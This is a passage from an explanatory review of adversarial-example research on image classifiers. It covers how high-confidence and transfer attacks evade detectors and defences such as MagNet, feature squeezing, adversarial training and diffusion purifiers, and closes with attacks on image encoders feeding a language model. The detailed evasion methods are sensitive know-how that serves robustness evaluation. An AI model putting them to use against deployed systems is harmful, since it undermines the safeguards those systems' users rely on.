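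Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) made the missing comparison in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. For each κ, they trained a new detector on examples from the same attack at that κ, which should favour the defender. The table shows the share of adversarial examples each detector caught.

| κ | Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, MNIST | Elastic-net, CIFAR-10 |
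| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.2% | 58.6% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 53.8% | 60.4% |
| 20 | 43.2% | 36.8% | 46.9% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 31.5% | 44.3% |
| 40 | 40.4% | 48.9% | 41.3% |

Higher confidence clearly helped the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, and most of the gain came by κ = 20. On MNIST, detection fell until κ = 30 and then recovered. The elastic-net attack evaded the detector more than half the time even at κ = 0, and raising confidence made little overall difference. Training one detector on a mixture of all five κ values didn't help. It caught less than 45% of the examples from each attack at every κ.

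Lu and colleagues then made the examples on a different classifier, which adds the problem of transfer. Their MNIST figures for the Carlini-Wagner attack make it possible to separate the two effects:

| κ | Fooled the target classifier | Detector caught | Fooled the classifier and evaded the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.1% | 25.9% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 42.0% | 34.7% | 28.5% |
| 40 | 94.8% | 36.3% | 61.4% |

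The last column is the share left after subtracting the examples that the detector caught and those that the classifier labelled correctly. The detector caught slightly more examples at κ = 40 than at κ = 0, so in this test higher confidence improved the attack by increasing transfer, not by making the examples harder to detect.

### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against an attacker who knew nothing about the detector, knew everything about it, or knew its design and training method but not its parameters. In the last case, the attacker trained a copy of the detector on separate data and relied on transfer.

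One of the preprint's listed contributions was that many defences fail to detect high-confidence examples. The published version makes this claim about adversarial examples in general. The broader wording fits the results better, since only a few of the ten cases compare confidence levels.

The clearest comparison is for a detector network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input. Low-confidence examples made on one copy of this detector fooled another copy 84% of the time. High-confidence examples fooled it 98% of the time, with 28% more distortion. Higher confidence helped, but the low-confidence attack also worked well.

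Another detector runs the classifier repeatedly with dropout, which switches off random neurons, and flags images whose predictions vary. Carlini and Wagner first tried to attack the classifier and the uncertainty score together, but the detector still caught 60% of examples. The score uses softmax probabilities, whose wide range of values makes the objective hard to optimise. They then averaged the attack's loss over several fixed dropout patterns. This succeeded 98% of the time on MNIST, with an average L2 distance of 3.68, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network. These examples transferred to a second model 90% of the time. Increasing the distance to 4.23 raised this to 98%. The larger distance probably came from a higher κ, but the paper doesn't name the setting.

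A third defence blurs each image by averaging every 3 × 3 block of pixels. Blurring corrected 80% of low-confidence examples. High-confidence examples could survive it, but only with three times the distortion. Knowing about the blur helped an attacker far more than raising confidence did, because the attacker could treat the blur as an extra layer of the network and needed no additional distortion.

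High confidence alone did not defeat two other detectors. One adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier, and the other trains a separate network to recognise adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner trained both on low-confidence MNIST examples, and both also detected high-confidence ones. To beat them, the attacker had to include the detector in the attack. This succeeded every time, with L2 distances of 2.26 and 2.31, compared with 2.05 for an undefended network. Examples made on a copy of the first detector transferred 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.3. Transfer between undefended networks also succeeded 98% of the time, at a distance of 5.1, so the detector added almost no protection.

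Confidence played no reported part in the remaining five cases:

- One detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes an image as a mixture of patterns ranked by how much they vary in the training data. It worked on MNIST mainly because ordinary digits have black borders, and attackers could evade it by changing only the highest-ranked patterns.
- A related defence classified images from those leading patterns alone. Its most robust version was still easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network.
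- A detector that applied PCA to the classifier's hidden layers rejected 92% of ordinary images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.
- A statistical test that compares whole sets of images couldn't distinguish 100 Carlini-Wagner examples from ordinary digits.
- Kernel density estimation measures how typical an image's features are of its assigned class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical than the originals. On MNIST, the attacker had to add a penalty for looking unusual, and the average L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81.

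### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) handles low- and high-confidence examples in different ways. Its main component is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Meng and Chen trained autoencoders on ordinary images so that unusual images would differ noticeably from their reconstructions. A detector rejects any image with a large reconstruction error. If the image passes, a "reformer" replaces it with its reconstruction before classification, which removes many small perturbations.

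Meng and Chen tested MagNet on Carlini-Wagner examples made against the same classifier without MagNet. They varied the confidence parameter κ from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. At every κ, MagNet detected or correctly classified more than 99% of the examples on MNIST and more than 80% on CIFAR-10. The reformer worked best at low confidence and the detector at high confidence. On CIFAR-10, the attack was most successful at intermediate confidence, where the changes were too large for the reformer to undo and too small for the detector to catch.

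Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, repeated the experiment with the elastic-net attack. On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded at most 10% of the time at any κ, while the elastic-net attack reached 90% at κ = 15. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack peaked at 52% at κ = 20, and the elastic-net attack at 80% at κ = 15. Changing the attack made a much larger difference on MNIST than any change in κ did. The elastic-net attack also worked best at moderate confidence.

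Lu and colleagues credit the L1 penalty for the attack's success, because it concentrates the change on fewer pixels. The size of the changes could also matter, but the reported distances are hard to interpret. For the most successful MNIST attack, they report average distances of 0.43 in L1 and 2.80 in L2. A change's L1 distance can't be smaller than its L2 distance, so the two figures can't be on the same scale. Lu and colleagues also had to train their own version of MagNet and couldn't reproduce the original results, so their version may have been weaker.

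Strengthening the defence with two more detectors, which compare the classifier's output before and after reconstruction, reduced the elastic-net attack's best success rate on MNIST to 56%. Larger autoencoders improved protection against Carlini-Wagner examples but raised the elastic-net attack's best rate to 94%.

Carlini and Wagner had already broken MagNet with a transfer attack that used very little confidence (κ = 1). In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), they assumed that the attacker knew the classifier and the defence's design, but not the parameters of its autoencoders. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for one perturbation that worked against all of them. Their objective also penalised examples that their copies of the detector would reject.

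The attack produced a randomly chosen target class 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The average L2 distance was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for attacks on the undefended classifier. In an earlier, similar transfer test on CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen used one autoencoder as the source and κ = 0, and other autoencoders restored the correct label more than 90% of the time. Carlini and Wagner changed both the number of sources and κ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. But a margin of 1 is small, so using 32 sources probably mattered more.

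### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing gives the strongest support for the idea that higher confidence helps an attacker avoid detection. The detector classifies an image twice, once as submitted and once after "squeezing" it, for example by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels. If the two sets of probabilities differ too much, it rejects the image. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported that a simple version of the detector had a detection accuracy of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10.

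Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested a version of feature squeezing that combines several squeezers. They started at κ = 10, the value its designers had used, and raised κ without adapting the attack to the detector. The table shows their untargeted results on 100 images from each dataset, with L2 distances averaged over successful examples.

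| Dataset | κ | Carlini-Wagner: success | Carlini-Wagner: L2 | Elastic-net: success | Elastic-net: L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 24% | 2.29 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 80% | 2.77 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 95% | 3.26 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 97% | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 46% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 78% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% | 1.55 |
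| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 100% | 2.67 |

Success rose steeply with κ for both attacks, and even more steeply with targeted attacks. When the target was the least likely class, the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate rose from 0% at κ = 10 to 100% at κ = 40 on MNIST and to 94% at κ = 50 on CIFAR-10.

As in the transfer experiments, the size of the change increased with κ. The MNIST results also show that κ wasn't the only factor. The elastic-net attack at κ = 20 succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 30, even though the elastic-net attack had a lower margin and a smaller L2 distance. Its largest change to any pixel was greater, at 0.92 compared with 0.75. Smoothing and rounding may remove many small changes more easily than a few large ones.

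Sharma and Chen also raised the budget of I-FGSM until its attacks succeeded 100% of the time on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, this took a maximum change of 0.07 per pixel and an average L2 distance of 1.83. On MNIST, it took a maximum change of 0.9 per pixel, which visibly damaged the digits. They did not measure I-FGSM's margins, so its success could be due to high confidence, larger perturbations or both.

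Besides raising κ, an attacker could defeat feature squeezing by searching directly for images that the classifier would treat the same way with and without squeezing, as He, Wei and colleagues did in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017). The designers replied in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) that this attack could alter any pixel by any amount, so its success rate was a poor measure of robustness. They also suggested choosing the squeezers at random, so that an attacker couldn't plan for them. High-confidence examples might still get past randomly chosen squeezers, since Sharma and Chen's attack needs no information about the squeezers.

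### Why do some detectors miss confident examples?

Detectors such as feature squeezing test whether a prediction changes when the image changes slightly. An adversarial example that barely crosses the decision boundary easily fails this test, but one that crosses it by a large margin can pass.

Suppose squeezing lowers the wrong class's margin by 6. With two classes, an example with a margin of 1 falls to −5, so its label changes and the wrong class's probability drops from 0.73 to 0.007. An example with a margin of 20 falls to 14, and its probability stays above 0.999999, so the detector measures almost no change. A threshold tuned on examples with small margins can therefore catch nearly all of them and still miss most confident ones. Squeezing may remove more margin from examples with larger perturbations, but the attack succeeds as long as enough is left.

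The softmax causes part of the problem, and a defender can correct for it. If the detector first divides the logits by a temperature of 10, the probabilities for the confident example become 0.88 and 0.80, a measurable difference. Meng and Chen used this method in MagNet's additional detectors and found that a high temperature improved detection of high-confidence examples, while a low temperature was better for low-confidence ones.

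The LID detector may miss confident examples for another reason. An image just past the boundary probably has features partway between two classes, so its neighbours are all fairly distant. Raising the margin should move its features further into the wrong class, close to ordinary images of that class. A detector trained at κ = 0 would therefore have learned the wrong pattern. This can't fully explain the misses, because detection on CIFAR-10 remained poor even when Lu and colleagues trained the detector on confident examples. On the detector's measure, confident examples seem to resemble ordinary images more closely than examples just past the boundary do.

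Other detectors measure how unusual the image or its logits are, and higher confidence can make an attack easier for them to detect. A higher κ produces larger changes to the image, which increase MagNet's reconstruction error, and abnormally high logits can trigger the test that Ozbulak and colleagues proposed. An attacker facing both kinds of detector needs enough margin to survive small changes to the image, but not so much that the image or its logits look abnormal.

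### What broke each defence

The "masked gradients" column covers both masking by design and practical difficulty in optimising against the detector.

| Defence | Masked gradients? | What broke it | Was confidence varied? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | Yes | Smooth substitute for the encoding, after transfer exposed the masking | No |
| Rebuilding from clean patches | Yes | Smooth substitute and averaging over randomness | No |
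| Stochastic activation pruning | Yes | Averaging over randomness | No |
| Random resizing and padding | Yes | Averaging over randomness | No |
| PixelDefend | Yes | Smooth substitute | No |
| Defense-GAN | Yes | Smooth substitute, with 45% success | No |
| LID detector | Yes, in the detector only | High-confidence examples that ignored the detector | Yes; a higher κ helped Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 |
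| "Adversarial" class and separate detector network | No | Attack on classifier and detector together; transfer from a copy | Yes; both still caught confident examples |
| Detector on inner layers | No | Attack on classifier and detector together; transfer from a copy | Yes; transfer rose from 84% to 98% |
| Dropout detector | Yes, through randomness and softmax | Averaging over dropout patterns; transfer | Probably; transfer rose from 90% to 98% |
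| Mean blur | No | Treating the blur as a network layer | Yes; confident examples survived with three times the distortion |
| PCA on pixels, including classification from leading patterns | No | Attack using only the leading patterns | No |
| PCA on hidden layers; statistical test on sets | Not shown | Ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples | No |
| Kernel density estimation | No | Ordinary examples on CIFAR-10; added penalty on MNIST | No |
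| MagNet | Not shown | Elastic-net examples; transfer from 32 autoencoders | Yes; moderate κ worked best |
| Feature squeezing | Partly, through rounding | Higher κ; attack designed around the squeezers | Yes; success rose steeply with κ |

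## What does it show when a high-confidence transfer attack fails?

A failed transfer attack shows only that one set of adversarial examples, made on one source model within one budget, did not fool the target. A successful attack that changes an image by less than the defender's stated limit proves that the target has a weakness within that limit, wherever the example came from.

The alignment formula of Demontis and colleagues shows how a vulnerable model can withstand a transfer attack. In the earlier example, a white-box attack raised the target's loss by 8 and a transfer attack raised it by only 4. If the target initially favours the correct class by 6, the white-box attack changes the label and the transfer attack fails. To succeed, the transfer attack would have needed an L2 distance above 3 instead of 2, or a cosine above 0.75 instead of 0.5.

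*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports a transfer attack that almost always failed against a vulnerable network, using an L∞ budget of 4/255 and images that every model classified correctly before the attack. PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled that network every time, but fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. PGD applied directly to the adversarially trained network fooled it 32.2% of the time, so the transfer test missed nearly all of its vulnerability to PGD. Low confidence probably doesn't explain the failed transfer, because PGD keeps increasing the source network's loss after the label has changed.

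### The wrong source model

In the paper that introduced κ, Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a defence should make high-confidence examples on an unsecured model and show that they fail to transfer to the defended one. They reasoned that a working defence must break transferability, since attackers could otherwise compute examples on the unsecured model and reuse them. Failed transfer is therefore necessary for robustness but not sufficient. An unsecured model is also a poor source of examples for testing adversarially trained networks.

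Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments show how much the source matters. Their 66 defended targets mislabelled an average of 12.3% of unaltered images. The table shows how many percentage points four of the attacks added to that error rate, using either ordinary sources or one moderately robust defended source.

| Attack | Ordinary sources | Defended source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPS | 4.6 | 10.1 |
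| Admix | 4.3 | 15.6 |
| VNI-FGSM | 3.4 | 17.2 |
| AutoAttack | 1.6 | 12.8 |

Unlike the first three attacks, which were designed to transfer, AutoAttack is a standard white-box test. Fenaux and colleagues ran it on the source models. Attacks made on undefended sources added 91 points of error against undefended targets but only 1.6 against defended ones. A designer who followed the 2017 recommendation literally could have taken the 1.6-point increase as strong evidence of robustness. Fenaux and colleagues point out that earlier transfer benchmarks used only undefended sources, and so underestimated the risk to defended models.

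### From requirement to cross-check

Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, took many of his recommendations directly from earlier papers, including the one with Wagner. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, then set out a longer checklist. For transfer, it has three steps:

1. Choose a source as similar to the defended model as possible.
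2. Make examples that the source assigns to a wrong class with high confidence.
3. Check that these examples succeed less often than a white-box attack.

They suggest starting with the undefended version of the same network, because optimisation works reliably on it and can produce high-confidence examples. They also recommend trying an adversarially trained source and attacking several sources together. They don't say what margin counts as high. A single figure would be hard to give because logit scales differ between networks.

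In 2017, defence designers had to show that transfer failed. In the 2019 guide, they instead compare transfer with a white-box attack. If transfer does better, the white-box attack is faulty, often because the defence masks its gradients. If transfer does worse, the white-box attack has passed one check, but the defence may still be weak against both attacks.

Carlini and colleagues recommend making such comparisons image by image. Suppose a white-box attack fools the model on 60 of 100 images and a transfer attack, as expected, fools it on fewer, say 20. If the white-box attack failed on 5 of those 20, the model's accuracy under attack is at most 35%, not 40%.

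The guide also includes a useful control, running the attack on a similar model without the defence. If transferred examples fail there too, we learn little about the defence from their failure against the defended model. But passing this control isn't enough. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, AutoAttack's examples passed it easily and were still a poor test of defended targets.

In the guide, Carlini and colleagues give attacks tailored to a particular defence higher priority than transfer. They count the lack of a tailored attack as a severe flaw, and list the detailed transfer test under common pitfalls. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how researchers developed tailored attacks on thirteen defences. They looked for possible weaknesses in each paper and its code, then usually wrote a loss function that gradient descent could follow. They chose a way to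 minimise it, and repeated the process using what they had learned from each attempt. Such an attack can include transfer, but doesn't have to.

AutoAttack has become the usual first test of a defence, and RobustBench, a public ranking, uses it to compare defended models. AutoAttack combines two forms of PGD with FAB, which searches for a nearby decision boundary, and Square, which only queries the model's outputs. None of the four attacks needs a source model. Square doesn't use gradients, so it can reveal when a defence is masking them, which was one of the main reasons for running a transfer test.

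Transfer is still a threat in its own right. Fenaux and colleagues argue that it is the most realistic of the three kinds of attack, because owners guard their models' parameters and can limit the number of queries. A defender who worries only about transfer therefore needs to test with adversarial examples made on many source models, including defended ones.

### Defences that move the boundary

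Some transfer attacks fail because the defence works. Adversarial training chooses the network's parameters w to solve

minimise over w the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

The inner maximum is the loss under the worst change δ within the budget, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. This maximum covers every transferred example within the budget. If the worst change leaves the correct class ahead by 2, every other change leaves it ahead by at least 2, including one with a margin of 40 on its source model.

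Adversarial training only approximates the worst change, usually with PGD, and only for the training images. It also doesn't require the network to classify images correctly when changes exceed ε. Ensemble adversarial training targets transfer more directly, and networks trained this way resisted most of the single-source attacks by Dong and colleagues.

The best-known test outside the trained budget used an MNIST network that Aleksander Mądry's research group had trained with PGD at ε = 0.3. The group invited others to attack it without changing any pixel by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen dropped that limit in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples* (2017). They created examples by attacking three ordinary networks of the same architecture together, then tested those examples on the defended network. The table gives untargeted results for 1,000 digits, with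 distances averaged over the successful examples.

| κ | Carlini-Wagner: success | L2 | Largest pixel change | Elastic-net: success | L2 | Largest pixel change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.70 | 0.42 | 39.9% | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 71.3% | 3.70 | 0.76 | 94.5% | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 99.1% | 5.60 | 0.94 | 99.6% | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| 70 | 99.0% | 8.10 | 0.99 | 99.8% | 7.72 | 1.00 |

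With random target classes, the success rate peaked at κ = 50, reaching 92.9% for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 98.5% for the elastic-net attack. At κ = 70, it had fallen to 34.8% and 67.2%. As in the earlier MNIST experiments, the optimiser may have been unable to change the pixels much further, because the largest changes were already close to 1.

Using more source networks appears to have improved transfer without requiring higher confidence or larger perturbations. With one source network and κ = 50, untargeted elastic-net examples succeeded 81.0% of the time, at an average L2 distance of 4.32. With three source networks and κ = 30, they succeeded 94.5% of the time, at an average distance of 4.19. The comparison is rough because κ may not mean the same thing for three networks as for one.

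These results don't count as breaking the defence. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack must stay within the limits a defence claims to withstand. They cite Sharma and Chen's work as useful research that deliberately exceeds those limits. The largest pixel change in each image averaged above 0.3 at every setting in the table. Once changes of 0.5 are allowed, no classifier can beat random guessing, because an attacker can turn every image into the same grey picture.

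The attack shows that robustness under one distance measure does not guarantee robustness under another. For MNIST, Carlini and colleagues put the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit below 9. The elastic-net examples at κ = 30 were less than half that distance from their originals. At κ = 70, the distances were about 8, close enough to 9 that some images may no longer clearly show the original digit.

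Sharma and Chen argued that a limit on the largest pixel change is a poor guide to what people can see. PGD needed ε = 0.8 to reach 99.9% success, and its examples had an average L2 distance of 13.27 and obvious noise. The elastic-net examples at κ = 10 had the same average largest pixel change but looked much cleaner, although far fewer of them succeeded. Sharma and Chen couldn't solve the problem by training with a larger budget, because when they retrained the network at ε = 0.4 or more, its accuracy fell to about 11% even on unaltered digits, which is close to chance.

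### Rejecting unconfident inputs

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suggest that adversarial training fails just outside its budget because it demands confident answers inside it, and the network can't extend those sensibly to unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks to become less confident as the change grows, so that a simple threshold can reject adversarial examples. For an adversarial change δ and K classes, the network learns to output

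λ(δ) · (the correct label) + (1 − λ(δ)) · (1/K for every class)

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

With ρ = 10 and ten classes, changing an image by a tenth of the budget lowers the target probability of the correct class to 0.41. Changing it by half the budget lowers the target to 0.101, so the network is trained to be almost completely uncertain. Half of each training batch is unaltered images, which keeps the network confident on those. Stutz and colleagues then set the threshold so that it rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images that the network classifies correctly.

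An attacker now needs the target to misclassify the input with high confidence. Ordinary PGD lowers the probability of the correct class, but with ten classes it could reduce that probability to zero and still leave each wrong class at only 0.11, so the threshold would reject the input. Stutz and colleagues therefore maximise the highest probability of any wrong class. They credit Ian Goodfellow and others with a similar method in 2019, which used targeted attacks to maximise confidence against such detectors.

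If the confidence threshold rejected the most confident mistake within the budget, it would also reject every other adversarial example within that budget. Real attacks may not find that mistake, so their failure doesn't prove that no adversarial example would get through. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a note on a software library for testing robustness, recommends spending more computing time on images whose wrong answers have not yet reached the threshold.

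A threshold also makes the source margin matter more in a transfer attack. In the earlier toy model, with a slope of 0.5, 96% of examples transferred at κ = 20. Suppose the target rejects any image with a margin below 5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.993 with two classes. The transfer rate falls to 69%, and the attacker must raise κ by 10 to get back to 96%. With a slope of 0.05, the increase would have to be 100.

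Stutz and colleagues trained only on L∞ examples. For each distance measure, they ran seven attacks, using up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 steps, and counted the worst result for each image. They report that their method was more robust than ordinary adversarial training to larger L∞ changes and to L2, L1 and L0 attacks, and more accurate on unaltered images.

They illustrate the gain in accuracy with a problem with only two inputs, exactly ε apart and with different labels. Adversarial training requires confident, contradictory answers at both points, so the best classifier it can produce gets the less common input wrong. If that input appears 30% of the time, the error rate is 30%. Their method allows uncertainty at a distance of ε, so its best classifier makes no errors.

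The confidence of a network trained this way is nearly flat around the edge of the budget, so its gradients give an attack little information. This resembles gradient masking. To guard against it, Stutz and colleagues improved the optimisation and included attacks that use only the model's outputs. High-confidence examples from several ordinary and adversarially trained sources would add a check that doesn't depend on the target's gradients.

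A rejection rule also gives attackers a new target. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that change a model's confidence without changing its predicted label, so a test that counts only changed labels would not detect them. An underconfidence attack could make the system reject an image it had classified correctly, and an overconfidence attack could make it accept one it had misclassified.

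### Masking that plain transfer missed

A transfer test can also fail to expose gradient masking. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) studied defences that combine adversarial training with label smoothing, which trains a network on less certain labels. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.75, the network is trained to assign a probability of 0.25 to the correct class and 0.083 to each of the others.

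They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using one-step attacks that started from a large random change. Raising the smoothing factor from 0 to 0.75 increased its accuracy under PGD from zero to about 75%. Most of this apparent robustness disappeared when they trained with ten-step attacks instead. They also give a short proof that smoothing weakens the gradients used in training, but its inequality doesn't hold for the correct class, so the experiments are the better evidence.

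PGD examples transferred from another ResNet-18 were weak against the smoothed network. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the examples that are specific to their source. Their own attack uses both networks. At each step, it computes the gradient of a loss through the target. This loss pushes the target's logits away from those it gave the original image and towards those the other network gives the altered image. The other network provides a direction for the attack, and the target's own parameters adapt that direction to the target.

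The largest effect was on Feature Scatter, one of the two defences that showed signs of masking in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 74.7%.

| Attack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| PGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps | 42.0% |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, 100 steps | 24.6% |
| Square, 5,000 queries | 24.7% |
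| AutoAttack's PGD with the logit ratio | 3.0% |
| Attack guided by a second network, 50 steps | 1.1% |

The second network was not essential, since changing the loss to the logit ratio had already reduced accuracy to 3.0%. However, the guided attack took only 88 minutes on CIFAR-100, compared with about 43 hours for the full AutoAttack. Naseer and colleagues add that defences of this kind generally pass the tests for masking proposed by Athalye and colleagues.

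### Recent purifiers and their shared weaknesses

Defences that clean each image with a diffusion model are the closest recent parallel. Many are randomised, and computing a gradient through their many steps can require more memory than is available. An attacker may therefore be unable to use the gradient even if it would be informative.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests eight purifiers in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The table shows the error rates for the five that use diffusion. The last three columns differ only in the source the attacker used to make the examples.

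| Purifier | No attack | Source: classifier alone | Source: blur and classifier | Source: small diffusion purifier and classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure (2022) | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion (2024) | 7.6% | 24.8% | 44.4% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff (2024) | 4.6% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense (2025) | 4.4% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| SSNI (2025) | 2.2% | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

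Examples made on the classifier alone always fooled it without a purifier, but four of the five purifiers removed almost all of their effect. The small diffusion purifier takes only three cleaning steps, so an attacker can compute gradients through it. The attack averages the gradient over five random runs at each of its 40 steps and keeps the image with the highest loss on the source. The error rate averaged 79.5% across all eight purifiers, which also include two kinds of filter and JPEG compression.

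The attack maximises confidence, but the study did not vary confidence, and the large differences in results came from changing the source model. An adversarial example has a good chance of fooling the target model after cleaning only if it still fools the source model after cleaning.

The results are consistent with gradient masking by randomness and long computation, but the study doesn't establish that masking caused them. That would require comparing them with an exact white-box attack on each purifier. Backward pass differentiable approximation produced an error rate of only 15.8% against DiffPure because it assumes that a purifier barely changes the image, but diffusion purifiers substantially change even unaltered images. The attacker also had the exact classifier used by the target, so the error rates could be lower against a system with a private classifier, although the results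 with the blur show that knowing the classifier was not enough by itself.

The study argues more broadly that defences built for the same purpose share weaknesses, so breaking one can expose the others. If so, switching at random between purifiers would add little protection. As further evidence, the study maps how each purifier responds to random noise, marking pixels that still vary with the noise as +1, those that always shift in one direction as −1, and those that barely move as 0. The maps of every pair of purifiers had a positive cosine similarity.

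That measure can be positive by chance. If two independent maps each had +1 at 80% of pixels and −1 at the rest, their expected similarity would be 0.36. The attack results are stronger evidence of a shared weakness.

The pattern is weaker among adversarially trained classifiers. PGD examples made on one of them fooled another 5.8% of the time on average, while direct attacks succeeded 14% to 42% of the time. It is stronger among adversarially trained image encoders, the components that pass an image to a language model. Examples made on one such encoder, FARE, caused a language model using another, SimCLIP, to answer questions about the image wrongly 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack. Examples made on the ordinary CLIP encoder never succeeded against SimCLIP.
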